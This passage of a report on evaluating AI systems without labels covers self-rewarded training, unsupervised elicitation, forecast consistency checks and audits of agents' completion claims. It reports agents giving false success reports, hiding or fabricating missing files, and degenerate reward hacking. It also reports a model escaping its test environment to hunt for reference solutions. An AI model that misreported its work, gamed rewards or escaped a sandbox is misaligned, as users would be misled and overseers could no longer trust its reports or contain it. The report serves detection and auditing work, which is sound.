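Developers try to raise agreement because it gives them a training signal that doesn't require correct answers, which are scarce in some subjects. The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is doing this.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used it for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answered each mathematics problem 32 times. The most common final answer became the label, and each attempt earned

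*r* = 1 if its answer matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise.

They ran this separately on three sets of problems: 12,000 from a dataset called MATH, 919 from past papers of an American competition called the AIME, and 17,398 from a harder collection called DAPO. They then checked the results against the true answers on competition problems outside the training data.

Self-rewarded training worked very well at first. On MATH and the AIME problems, the self-rewarded model reached about the same peak accuracy as one trained on true answers. On all three datasets, its peak accuracy was about double the original model's.

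On DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. The self-assigned reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The researchers read the outputs and found near-random text followed by the same final answer for almost every question. A developer watching only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

The maximum reward for any attempt is 1. A model that gives the same answer to every problem always matches its own majority, so it earns the maximum every time. A model that solved every problem correctly would also earn the maximum every time, so the reward can't distinguish the two. Which one training produces depends on which is easier to learn, and for hard problems the constant answer is much easier.

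Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- Hold out 1% of the DAPO problems with true answers, about 170 of them, and stop training when accuracy on those peaks. This kept accuracy close to its best on the other test sets too.
- Take the majority answers once, from the original model, and keep them fixed. Training stayed stable and did about as well as with labels that changed along the way.
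- Train only on the easiest third of the problems. Choosing them by the size of the majority, which needs no labels, held off the collapse for three passes through the data.

Only the first of these can detect a collapse, because the other two do not measure accuracy. The researchers knew the other two had worked because they had test sets with true answers.

### Why these rewards strengthen the first preference

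He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the early gains with a theory they call *sharpening*. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) For a majority-vote reward on one problem, it goes like this:

1. The model answers the problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the label.
2. Attempts with that answer earn 1 and all others earn 0.
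3. Training makes the rewarded answer more likely, subject to a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the previous version of the model. If training went all the way to the best trade-off, the result would be: new odds of the majority answer = old odds × *e*^(1/*β*).
4. The majority answer is now more common, so it wins the next vote too, and its odds rise again.

Suppose the model's most likely answer starts with a 40% share, or odds of 2 to 3, and each round of training triples those odds. Its share rises to 67%, then 86%, then 95%, whether or not it is correct. Real training covers only part of that distance in each round, so it takes longer, but He and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100% as long as the answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely.

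Sharpening therefore helps when the model's most common answer is right. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters the rest over many wrong ones ends up always right, but if it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, it ends up always wrong. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 problems one at a time, its most common answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer. This experiment rewarded confidence instead of using a majority vote, but the researchers show that the same theory covers both.

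On the full DAPO collection, accuracy rose and then fell with all five self-derived rewards. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability, while rewarding average confidence per word led to repetitive text. With majority voting, accuracy declined more slowly. The researchers tuned four training settings for each reward, but even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

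The theorem doesn't fully explain the collapse. If the most common answer to each problem stayed the same, the model would end up giving its original majority answer every time. Its accuracy would level off at that of the original majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single attempt. For accuracy to fall below where it started, the most common answers have to change. This probably happens because all problems share the same network, so training on some alters the answers to others. The results on small datasets fit this explanation. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, but training on 512 or more ended in collapse, and the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32.

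These rewards have worked best on small datasets. Training on the 40 problems of one competition, without their answers, improved accuracy on those problems and on another competition. He and colleagues also picked 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was nearly always wrong, and training on those labels still improved accuracy on two competitions. So a gain in accuracy is not evidence that the majority labels were right. Some of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected format, which is how another group, cited by He and colleagues, explains early improvements.

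They also propose comparing models before ordinary training by the step at which each one collapses, which takes little compute, because models that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on true answers. This indicator requires the true answers, although they describe it as needing none. They define it as the step where "reward accuracy" falls below 1%, and reward accuracy is a comparison with the true answers. Measures described as label-free quite often use labels somewhere, so they are worth checking.

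### Extracting labels from a model

A more ambitious case for consistency is that a language model may encode the correct answers to a task without reliably outputting them, and that these answers should be more consistent with each other than its mistakes are. *Unsupervised elicitation* is an attempt to extract the correct answers without labels.

The idea got much of its early attention from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Its method, *contrast-consistent search*, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It reads the model's internal activity for each version and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to turn that activity into two probabilities of truth, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. The training minimises

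[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from assigning 50% to both. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize both terms of the contrast-consistent search loss by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could set *p*⁺, its probability for the "yes" answer, to 1 and *p*⁻, its probability for "no", to 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms would then be zero, the best possible score, though the probe's output has nothing to do with truth. The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also tested which ones training finds.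 They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and used probes to classify the reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the probes learned the stated opinion of a character called Alice. The experiments used models that are now long out of date, such as Chinchilla, but the proof applies to any model.

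A probe can separate true statements from false ones without showing which group is true, because swapping the two groups leaves the score unchanged. The same ambiguity arises in the two-rater case, where the raters' accuracy could be either 95% or 5%. Researchers have usually used the labels to decide which group is which.

Later methods ask for more than two probabilities that add up. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), the method is *internal coherence maximization*. It starts from a few examples with random labels and adds or revises labels one at a time, looking for a set that scores well on

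*α* × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (the number of contradictions).

Labels contradict each other if, for example, they mark two solutions to the same problem as correct when the final answers differ. The second term, which covers contradictions, is needed because a model can also easily predict labels that are all the same. Without this term, the search on one of the datasets almost always ended with identical labels.

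The results were so good that the researchers suspected a mistake and had a colleague replicate them with separate code. Models trained on the method's labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at spotting false claims and wrong mathematical solutions, and better than models trained on crowdsourced human labels at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. The method reached 80% accuracy at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, the same as with true labels, while people reached 60%. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scores replies during training, on about 400,000 examples without human labels. This model scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels.

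In these tasks, then, a model's consistency carried about as much information about truth as a set of human labels. But the researchers learned this by comparing the results with labels, and they could not have found where the method fails from the coherence score alone. They showed one such failure with a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun.

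Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for such failures under more realistic conditions. They didn't run Wen and colleagues' exact method, but they included a cheaper one that earlier work had found to produce labels of similar accuracy. They tested three difficulties:

- **A more prominent feature than truth.** When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On statements by politicians, nearly all the methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.
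- **Lopsided data.** The methods had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing almost only safe ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75.
- **Questions with no answer.** Given a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

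Surprisingly, two of the methods did at least as well when every mathematical solution in the training data was wrong as when half were right. But Canavan and colleagues worry most about "silent" failures. People want to use these methods on tasks where they can't check the answers, so nobody would notice if a method labelled something other than what they intended.

### Contradictions can prove a system wrong

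Disagreement supports firmer conclusions than agreement does. In the two-rater case, the 95% ceiling holds however the errors are related, because at least one rater must be wrong whenever they disagree. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies the same reasoning to systems whose answers people can't verify. If a system gives two forecasts that contradict each other, at least one is wrong, although the contradiction doesn't show which.

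Checking agreement is useful in forecasting, where the true outcomes may be years away. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a candidate will win and a 60% chance that the same candidate will not. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. These two forecasts score (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26 whether the candidate wins or loses. Forecasting 50% for both would score 0.25 either way, so we know before the election that the system's forecasts will score worse.

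Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this into a test with ten such rules. They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They then compared forecasters' violations with their Brier scores on questions with known outcomes. For all ten rules combined, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of violation. The rule with the highest correlation, 0.92, was about conditional probabilities. But the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100% had a correlation of −0.36 on one set of questions, meaning that forecasters who followed it more closely tended to have worse Brier scores.

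Paleka and colleagues say that consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because stronger models are better at both. To test whether consistency itself improves forecasts, they adjusted a model's forecasts to obey one or two of the consistency rules. The forecasts became more consistent on those rules, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on the others. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question also passes several of the consistency checks.

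Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, repeated this kind of comparison with GPT-5.1, which could search the news, on nearly 1,600 questions:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the ordering rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model to reconcile the forecasts | 4.0% worse | −100% |
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | 2.8% better | −100% |
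| Average ten runs | 6.6% better | −53% |
| Train a model to reconcile forecasts, using past outcomes | 9.3% better | −83% |

Under the ordering rule, for example, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one. The two methods that removed every violation were the least accurate of the four. The most accurate method was trained partly on actual outcomes. Outcomes weren't the only reason for its success, since the gain shrank to 2.7% when the model couldn't see the reasoning behind each forecast. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on outcomes alone also reduced contradictions. Better accuracy seems to lead to consistency more reliably than the reverse.

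Contradictions within a single model's answers can also help locate errors. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) had seven recent models estimate the same probability in two ways. For example, a model might estimate directly how likely a report was to be true, given its source's record. In separate calls, it would estimate how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the report was to be true if the source was careful and if it was careless. Those estimates combine into a second answer, which should match the first. In every model, larger gaps between the two answers tended to come with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some correlation is inevitable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

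A small gap is much less informative. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most coherent model, with its two routes differing by the equivalent of about 2 percentage points for a probability near 50%, but its direct answers were off by about 8 points on the same scale. When the routes disagreed, which one was more accurate depended on the model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash it was usually the combined answer, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro it was the direct one. Potash could establish this only because every question had a known true probability.

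### Which decisions an agreement score can support

A workable rule is to rely on agreement for decisions that would still be sound if every agreed answer were wrong, and to collect labels for the others.

| Decision | Is an agreement score enough? |
|---|---|
| Noticing that a new version behaves differently | Yes, but it doesn't show whether the change is an improvement |
| Deciding which cases people should check first | Yes, if they also check some cases where the answers agree |
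| Rejecting a claim of very high accuracy | Yes, if there are enough contradictions |
| Using the majority answer as the system's output | Only as a default, until labels show whether it helps |
| Reporting accuracy | No |
| Choosing the better of two models or versions | No |
| Deciding when to stop training on a self-derived reward | No, though a small labelled set may be enough |
| Letting a system act without review when its answers agree | No |

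The same rule covers an agent that passes tests it wrote itself, which a later section discusses.

Shared errors occur only among the cases where raters agree, so evaluators will miss them if they use all their scarce labels on disagreements, where they already know that something is wrong. In the two-rater example, the only unknown was *b*, the share of questions on which both raters are wrong, and evaluators can estimate it directly from a random sample of agreed cases. If experts label 100 of these cases and find 10 wrong, then *b* is about 10% of 0.9, or 0.09, and each rater's accuracy is about 86%. Allowing for sampling error, that accuracy is roughly between 79% and 91%, compared with a possible range of 5% to 95% before the labeling.

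## Checking reports of completed tasks against what happened

Companies often track their agents on a dashboard, which may show how many runs have ended, how many tickets have closed or how many "done" messages the agents have sent. An agent can produce all three without doing the task. A run ends when the agent stops, and if the agent can close its own tickets, a closed ticket is only the agent's claim that the task is done.

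*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 80 files to review and to fix where possible. It reported that it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11. This second-hand anecdote doesn't show how often such things happen. A simple check of which files the agent had opened was enough to disprove its report, but a list of all 80 would not have proved that it reviewed them properly.

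### How to audit a completion rate

1. Before looking at any runs, write down what should be true once the task is done. For a refund, $686 has gone back to the customer's card and no other order has changed.
2. Write a *state check*, which compares the relevant records with that description and ignores the agent's report.
3. Record the agent's claim separately, as success, failure or no claim. Hide the result of the check from the agent until it has made the claim.
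4. Count the runs for each combination of claim and outcome.
5. Publish the number of false successes next to the completion rate.

The state check has to cover unwanted changes as well as wanted ones. One task in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* is to mark five unread invoice emails as read. An agent fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five plus an unrelated message.

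The check must also be run on the right object. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy." The service was healthy but still running an older version without the fix, so checking only its health would have passed the run.

If checking every run is impractical, the auditor can check a random sample of runs for each kind of claim, plus a random sample of runs that ended without a claim.

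Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, published the counts that step 4 calls for. Their agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot, with three attempts at each of 25 tasks. To end an attempt, an agent called a function and stated whether it had succeeded, while a hidden program checked the outcome. These are the results for two of the agents:

| Agent's claim | GPT-6 Astra, task done | GPT-6 Astra, task not done | Claude Opus 5, task done | Claude Opus 5, task not done |
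|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 54 | 3 | 36 | 13 |
| Failure | 1 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| No claim | 0 | 3 | 1 | 11 |

GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 76% of its attempts and succeeded in 73%. Claude Opus 5 claimed success in 65% and succeeded in 49%. The attempts without a claim all ran out of time or tool calls before the model made one, so they belong in a separate row.

Write *b* for the number of false successes, *c* for the number of real successes that the agent did not claim, and *n* for the number of runs. Then

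claimed success rate − true success rate = (*b* − *c*)/*n*.

The two kinds of error cancel, so a completion rate can be exactly right even if many of the reports behind it are wrong.

Successes that an agent doesn't report can be common. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on household tasks in a simulator and scored the final state and the final report separately. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, each reached the goal in about 40% of episodes. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal and also made a correct final report in 37% of all episodes, compared with only 17% for InternVL3.5-38B. An agent might turn on a lamp as instructed, fail to notice that it had done so, and keep moving around until it ran out of steps. A dashboard that counts claimed successes would underestimate how often such an agent completes its tasks.

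### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the most detailed count of false successes, using two existing benchmarks. One of them, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A language model plays the customer, the agent answers and uses the company's tools, and a program then compares the system's final state with the state the task should have produced. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

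The benchmark does not record what agents claim, so Advani inferred it by checking the last message of each failed run against two lists of phrases. The first list has phrases that signal completion ("successfully", "has been", "all set"), and the second has phrases that signal an admission or a handover ("I cannot", "shall I proceed"). A failed run counts as a false success if its last message matches only the first list, as an honest failure if it matches only the second, and as ambiguous if it matches both or neither.

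| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

Only the agent can change the records in the airline and retail tasks, but in the telecom tasks the simulated customer can also check the state. Presumably a customer whose phone still doesn't work will say so before the agent can close the conversation. Advani offers this as a hypothesis, because only one domain works this way, it has just 15 false successes, and it differs from the other two in other ways. Still, it suggests a simple safeguard of letting the person who wanted the task done confirm it before the ticket closes.

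If every true success ended in a completion claim, a company dashboard that counted those claims across all 9,876 conversations would overstate success by between 6.2 and 9.9 percentage points. The true success rate is 82.5%, or 8,146 runs. Including the 616 false successes Advani found would raise the dashboard's count to 8,762, or 88.7%. If all 361 ambiguous runs also contained a claim, the count would be 9,123, or 92.4%.

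The assumption about true successes matters because Advani applied the phrase lists only to failures. If agents had not claimed 616 of the true successes (about one in thirteen), the dashboard would show exactly 82.5%, and nobody would suspect that 616 customers had received a false confirmation.

The same 616 runs make up 6% of all runs, 7% of claims (on the same assumption) and 36% of failures. For a customer who has just read "your refund has been processed", the relevant figure is the share of claims, which was 11–12% in the airline and retail tasks and 0.4% in telecom. The share of failures matters to someone who relies on agents to report their own failures.

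The share of failures that a model misreports can be a misleading basis for comparison, because models fail at different rates. This share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. But a model that fails in 5% of runs and misreports 79% of those failures would give a false report in about 4% of runs, while one that fails in 40% of runs and misreports 13% of those failures would do so in about 5%.

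### How far to trust the labels

Manual labels for 200 failures matched the phrase lists' labels in 91.5% of cases and confirmed 92 of the 100 false successes in the sample. If that rate held for all 616 false successes, about 50 would be mislabelled. The check left out the ambiguous runs, so its results don't apply to them.

Matching on these phrases can misclassify messages. "Your order has been delivered, so it is not eligible for cancellation" contains "has been" and none of the admissions, so an honest refusal would count as a false success. "I am sorry for the delay. Your refund has been processed" matches both lists and would count as ambiguous, though it plainly claims the refund was made. The false-success category also mixes different faults, since it includes both an agent that refunded the wrong amount and one that refunded nothing.

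AppWorld, the other benchmark, avoids the wording problem because its agents finish each task by writing "success" or "fail" in a database. The tasks involve apps for things such as email, shopping and payments, and tests then check what changed in the apps. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. Advani's counts also imply that about 71% of all the "success" entries by these agents were false.

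That figure also calls for caution. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs in the data because they wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever had happened. A dashboard built on their entries would show no failures among finished runs. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

State checks miss another kind of fault, which Advani calls corrupt success after a study by Cao and colleagues. An agent may reach the right final state by skipping a required policy check or inventing a message. Cao and colleagues found such violations in 27–78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes, though they relied partly on a judge model to find them. If the procedure matters, the definition in step 1 should include it.

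### Why judge models missed false successes

A company could try replacing the state check with a judge model that reads each transcript. Advani tested this with five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on about 200 tau2-bench runs, roughly half of them false successes and half true ones. Advani measured their *AUROC*, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

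Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best result, 0.64, when it did not see the agent's closing message. Checklists and turn-by-turn instructions did not help much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 even when Advani supplied the task's specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

Advani attributes this to judges taking confident closing language as evidence. Three of the judges rated runs with completion phrases as more complete than runs with admissions, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is probably only part of the reason, because the best judge scored only 0.61 even after everything the agent wrote was removed. The judges may also have been poor at working out from a list of tool calls whether the final state was right.

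Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but this test shows very little. The judges assessed whether the task was complete, and the AUROC measured how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a perfect judge would answer "no" for every run and score about 0.5.

As an alternative, Advani trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in each transcript. Their AUROC was about 0.83 on customer-service tasks held out of training, well above the best judge's. It fell to about 0.7 when the classifiers were trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. A company would therefore need some runs with known outcomes from its own domain to use one. Advani recommends such classifiers only for choosing which runs people should review.

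The headline comparison exaggerates the classifier's advantage. When each method flagged 10% of runs for review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and nearly half of those in the judge's, where even a perfect method that flagged 10% of runs could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes.

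### Harder tasks and ordinary work

Several later studies measured completion claims on deliberately difficult tasks. The rates of false claims they found don't apply to everyday use, because difficulty alone raises the share of claims that are false. Suppose an agent claims success on every task it completes and on 80% of those it fails. If it completes 95% of its tasks, about 4% of its claims are false. If it completes only 50% because the tasks are harder, the share of false claims rises to 44%, even though it still claims success on 80% of its failures.

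The browser study from the opening section is the clearest case. It ran each of 519 tasks with and without a disruption, which had to be one that a competent user could notice and work around. The disruptions lowered the success rates of six agents by 23 percentage points on average. On a subset of the tasks, people's success rate fell by 10 points on their first attempt and by about 6 when they repeated the task.

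This study's false-claim rates also count more than false statements. They cover every run that the agent ended with its completion action, even if the agent never said that it succeeded.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 robot tasks. The tasks were designed to go beyond picking up and placing objects, and included finding a fake coin with a balance and inserting a graphics card. The robot could keep going after reaching the goal, and the agent had to decide when to stop without seeing the official verdict.

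| Setting | Tasks that agents completed | Completion claims that were false | Failures that ended in a completion claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customer service | 82% | 7% | 36% |
| Disrupted web pages | 15–45% | 54–85% | 93% of the failures that the researchers classified |
| Robot tasks, Bai and colleagues' study | 70–72% | 22–26% | 71–82% |
| Robot tasks, Lyu and colleagues' study (best three agents) | 45–73% | 5–27% | 15–34% |

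GPT-6 Astra was tested in both robot studies. It reported completion after 71% of its failures in one and 15% in the other. The tasks, tools and ways to end an attempt all differed between the studies, so the rate seems to depend on the whole set-up as much as on the model.

The agents often had evidence that they had failed. When Bai and colleagues gave a fresh judge only the final images that the agent had already received, the judge recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. The agents had made most of those claims without looking again. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model, so that model could recognise these failures when asked to look.

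Checking single actions did not help. Bai and colleagues ran only 60 episodes in each condition. With no checks, the agent falsely claimed completion in 14 of 16 failures (87.5%). When it was told whether each grasp and placement had worked, it did so in 13 of 16 (81.2%). When failed actions were also retried automatically, it did so in 15 of 20 (75.0%). The share fell, but the counts are small, and there was one more false claim with automatic retries than with no checks.

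In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 200 tasks that an agent could not properly complete because a tool was broken or a file was missing or useless. When the agent could not open the file it needed, the share of runs in which it failed to mention this ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. Some agents made up the missing file and saved it. Strict answer formats, such as multiple choice, made concealment much more common, so an agent needs somewhere in its answer to report that it could not open the file. All 11 models tested are now out of date, and GPT-5 judged the runs.

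The best evidence for ordinary work comes from the study of coding agents' reports. The study took 435 work reports from a random sample of real sessions between developers and agents and compared them with the records of what the agent had done. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one statement that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more.

This does not mean that 37% of the tasks failed. One agent reported a list with "infinite scroll" when it had built a "Load more" button, which might have suited the user just as well. In a separate set of 339 false or unsupported statements, 69% overstated what the agent's work achieved. These statements all came from cases in which a user had complained and the agent had admitted the error, so they lean towards mistakes that users notice. Sorting out such a case took 4.3 more messages from the user on average,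 and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

Judge models did better in the same study than in Advani's. When simply asked to find unfaithful statements, GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of them, and 79% of the statements it flagged were unfaithful. When asked to compare each statement with the records, using a list of common types of error, it caught 87%, and 91% of those it flagged were unfaithful. So a recent model with proper instructions can check transcripts well. Still, the people who labelled the statements read the same records and set aside any statements the records could not settle. A judge like this can catch a report that conflicts with the log, but if the log itself is wrong or incomplete, only checking the outcome will help.

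### The same gap in aggregate measures

Even when every recorded event is real, a total can measure the wrong stage of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared what happened next. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

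| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. A manager who counted lines of code would report a seventeenfold gain. The number of new apps grew overall across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of the four.

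Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases, which limits how much of the extra code is released. The gap can therefore arise without any false reports. Releases are also an imperfect measure of outcomes, because one release may contain far more than another. The study could judge quality only indirectly, and it leaves out software that companies build for internal use, where much of the benefit might be.

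*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. The paper adds that such figures do not show how much more usable software people got.

Facebook published a *proactive rate* for hate speech, the share of the hate speech it removed that its systems had found before any user reported it. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, a reply by the executive responsible, Rosen (2021) reports that this rate was 23.6% when the company began publishing it and had since risen above 97%. The denominator includes only hate speech that Facebook itself removed, so the rate leaves out any that nobody found.

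Rosen was responding to an October 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report based on internal documents. According to *Facebook disputes report artificial intelligence hate speech violence* (2021), the *Journal* reported that a team of employees had found in March 2021 that automated systems were removing posts that accounted for only 3–5% of views of hate speech.

Both figures can be right. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts and the company removes 400 of them, 388 that its systems found and 12 that users reported. The proactive rate is 97%, but the systems have caught only 3.9% of the hateful posts. Now suppose reporting becomes harder and users report only 6 of those 12 posts. The proactive rate rises to 98.5%, even though six more hateful posts stay up. Similarly, the *Journal* reported that two years earlier Facebook had cut the time human reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and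 made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its AI look more successful than it was.

Replying for the company, Rosen agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that people should look at *prevalence*, the share of content views that contain hate speech. This was about 0.05% and had fallen by almost half in three quarters. ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* reports that a spokesman, Andy Stone, said the low percentages left out measures other than removal, such as ranking flagged posts lower in people's feeds.

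These are fair points, and prevalence is the better measure of what users experience. But it doesn't measure how much of the hate speech the systems catch, because it also falls when people post less of it. The company also estimated prevalence itself, although Rosen said it had committed to an outside audit.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (2021) gives both kinds of figure for content that incites violence. Facebook removed 13.6 million pieces of this content and found 96.7% of them before anyone reported them. Of every 10,000 views, 4 to 5 were of content that broke the rule. A reader would also need an estimate of how much content Facebook's systems missed to calculate the share they caught.

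## Choosing and building independent ground truth

The state checks in the last section test what Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the *outcome*, the state of the environment when a run ends. The *transcript* is the complete record of the run, including the agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked" in the transcript, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

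Evaluators can check a booking by looking up the reservation, but diagnoses, proofs and forecasts need other sources of ground truth. Even the best of these sources can let the system affect its own score.

### Six sources compared

| Source | Cost and delay | Typical fault | What the system could still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State checks | Cheap once written, with immediate results | Missed side effects | The records, if it can write to them directly |
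| Hidden tests | Skilled work to write, with immediate results | Tests that are too loose or too strict | Its access to the tests, if it can find them or work them out from feedback |
| Faults planted in known-good material | Cheap, with immediate results | Faults that are too easy, or that are not really faults | The choice of faults, if a related model plants them |
| Machine-checked proofs | Hard to write, quick to check | A formal statement that differs from the intended one | The formal statement, if it writes that too |
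| Events that resolve later | Often free, after weeks or years | Missing outcomes | The event itself, if people act on the system's output |
| Blind expert labels | Expensive, after days or weeks | Slips and real disagreement | The experts, if they consult it while labelling |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks such checks by strength, with formal proof verifiers first, then executable tests and physical experiments, and human judgment and model opinion together at the bottom. This order is sensible if strength means how hard it is to get a false claim past the check. But only people can say what a task was for, and the checks at the top work only if somebody wrote that purpose down correctly.

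Hidden tests are independent only while the system being tested cannot see them. *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a 2026 paper on software written by agents, recommends withholding the tests from the agent that builds the software. Leaving them out of the prompt may not be enough. Anthropic found that Claude had an unfair advantage on some internal tasks because it could read the code history left by earlier attempts, so every run should start from a clean copy. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's reference solutions.

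Planting faults produces an answer key with little extra work. *Evaluating a self-healing content agent* introduced errors into published documents known to be clean, had an agent repair them, and used the original human-written documents as the answers. The method works less well where several repairs are acceptable. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) proposes the same approach for physics papers and warns that an agent can find a flipped sign by checking the algebra, without understanding the physics. A better fault keeps the algebra consistent but gets the physics wrong, such as a formula applied where it doesn't hold. If a model plants the faults, a person has to confirm that each one is an error.

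The test also needs documents with no planted errors, to measure false alarms. Finding 45 of 50 planted errors is not impressive if the system also reports errors in 40 of 50 clean documents. If a supposedly clean document contains a real mistake, a system that reports it will be wrongly penalized for a false alarm.

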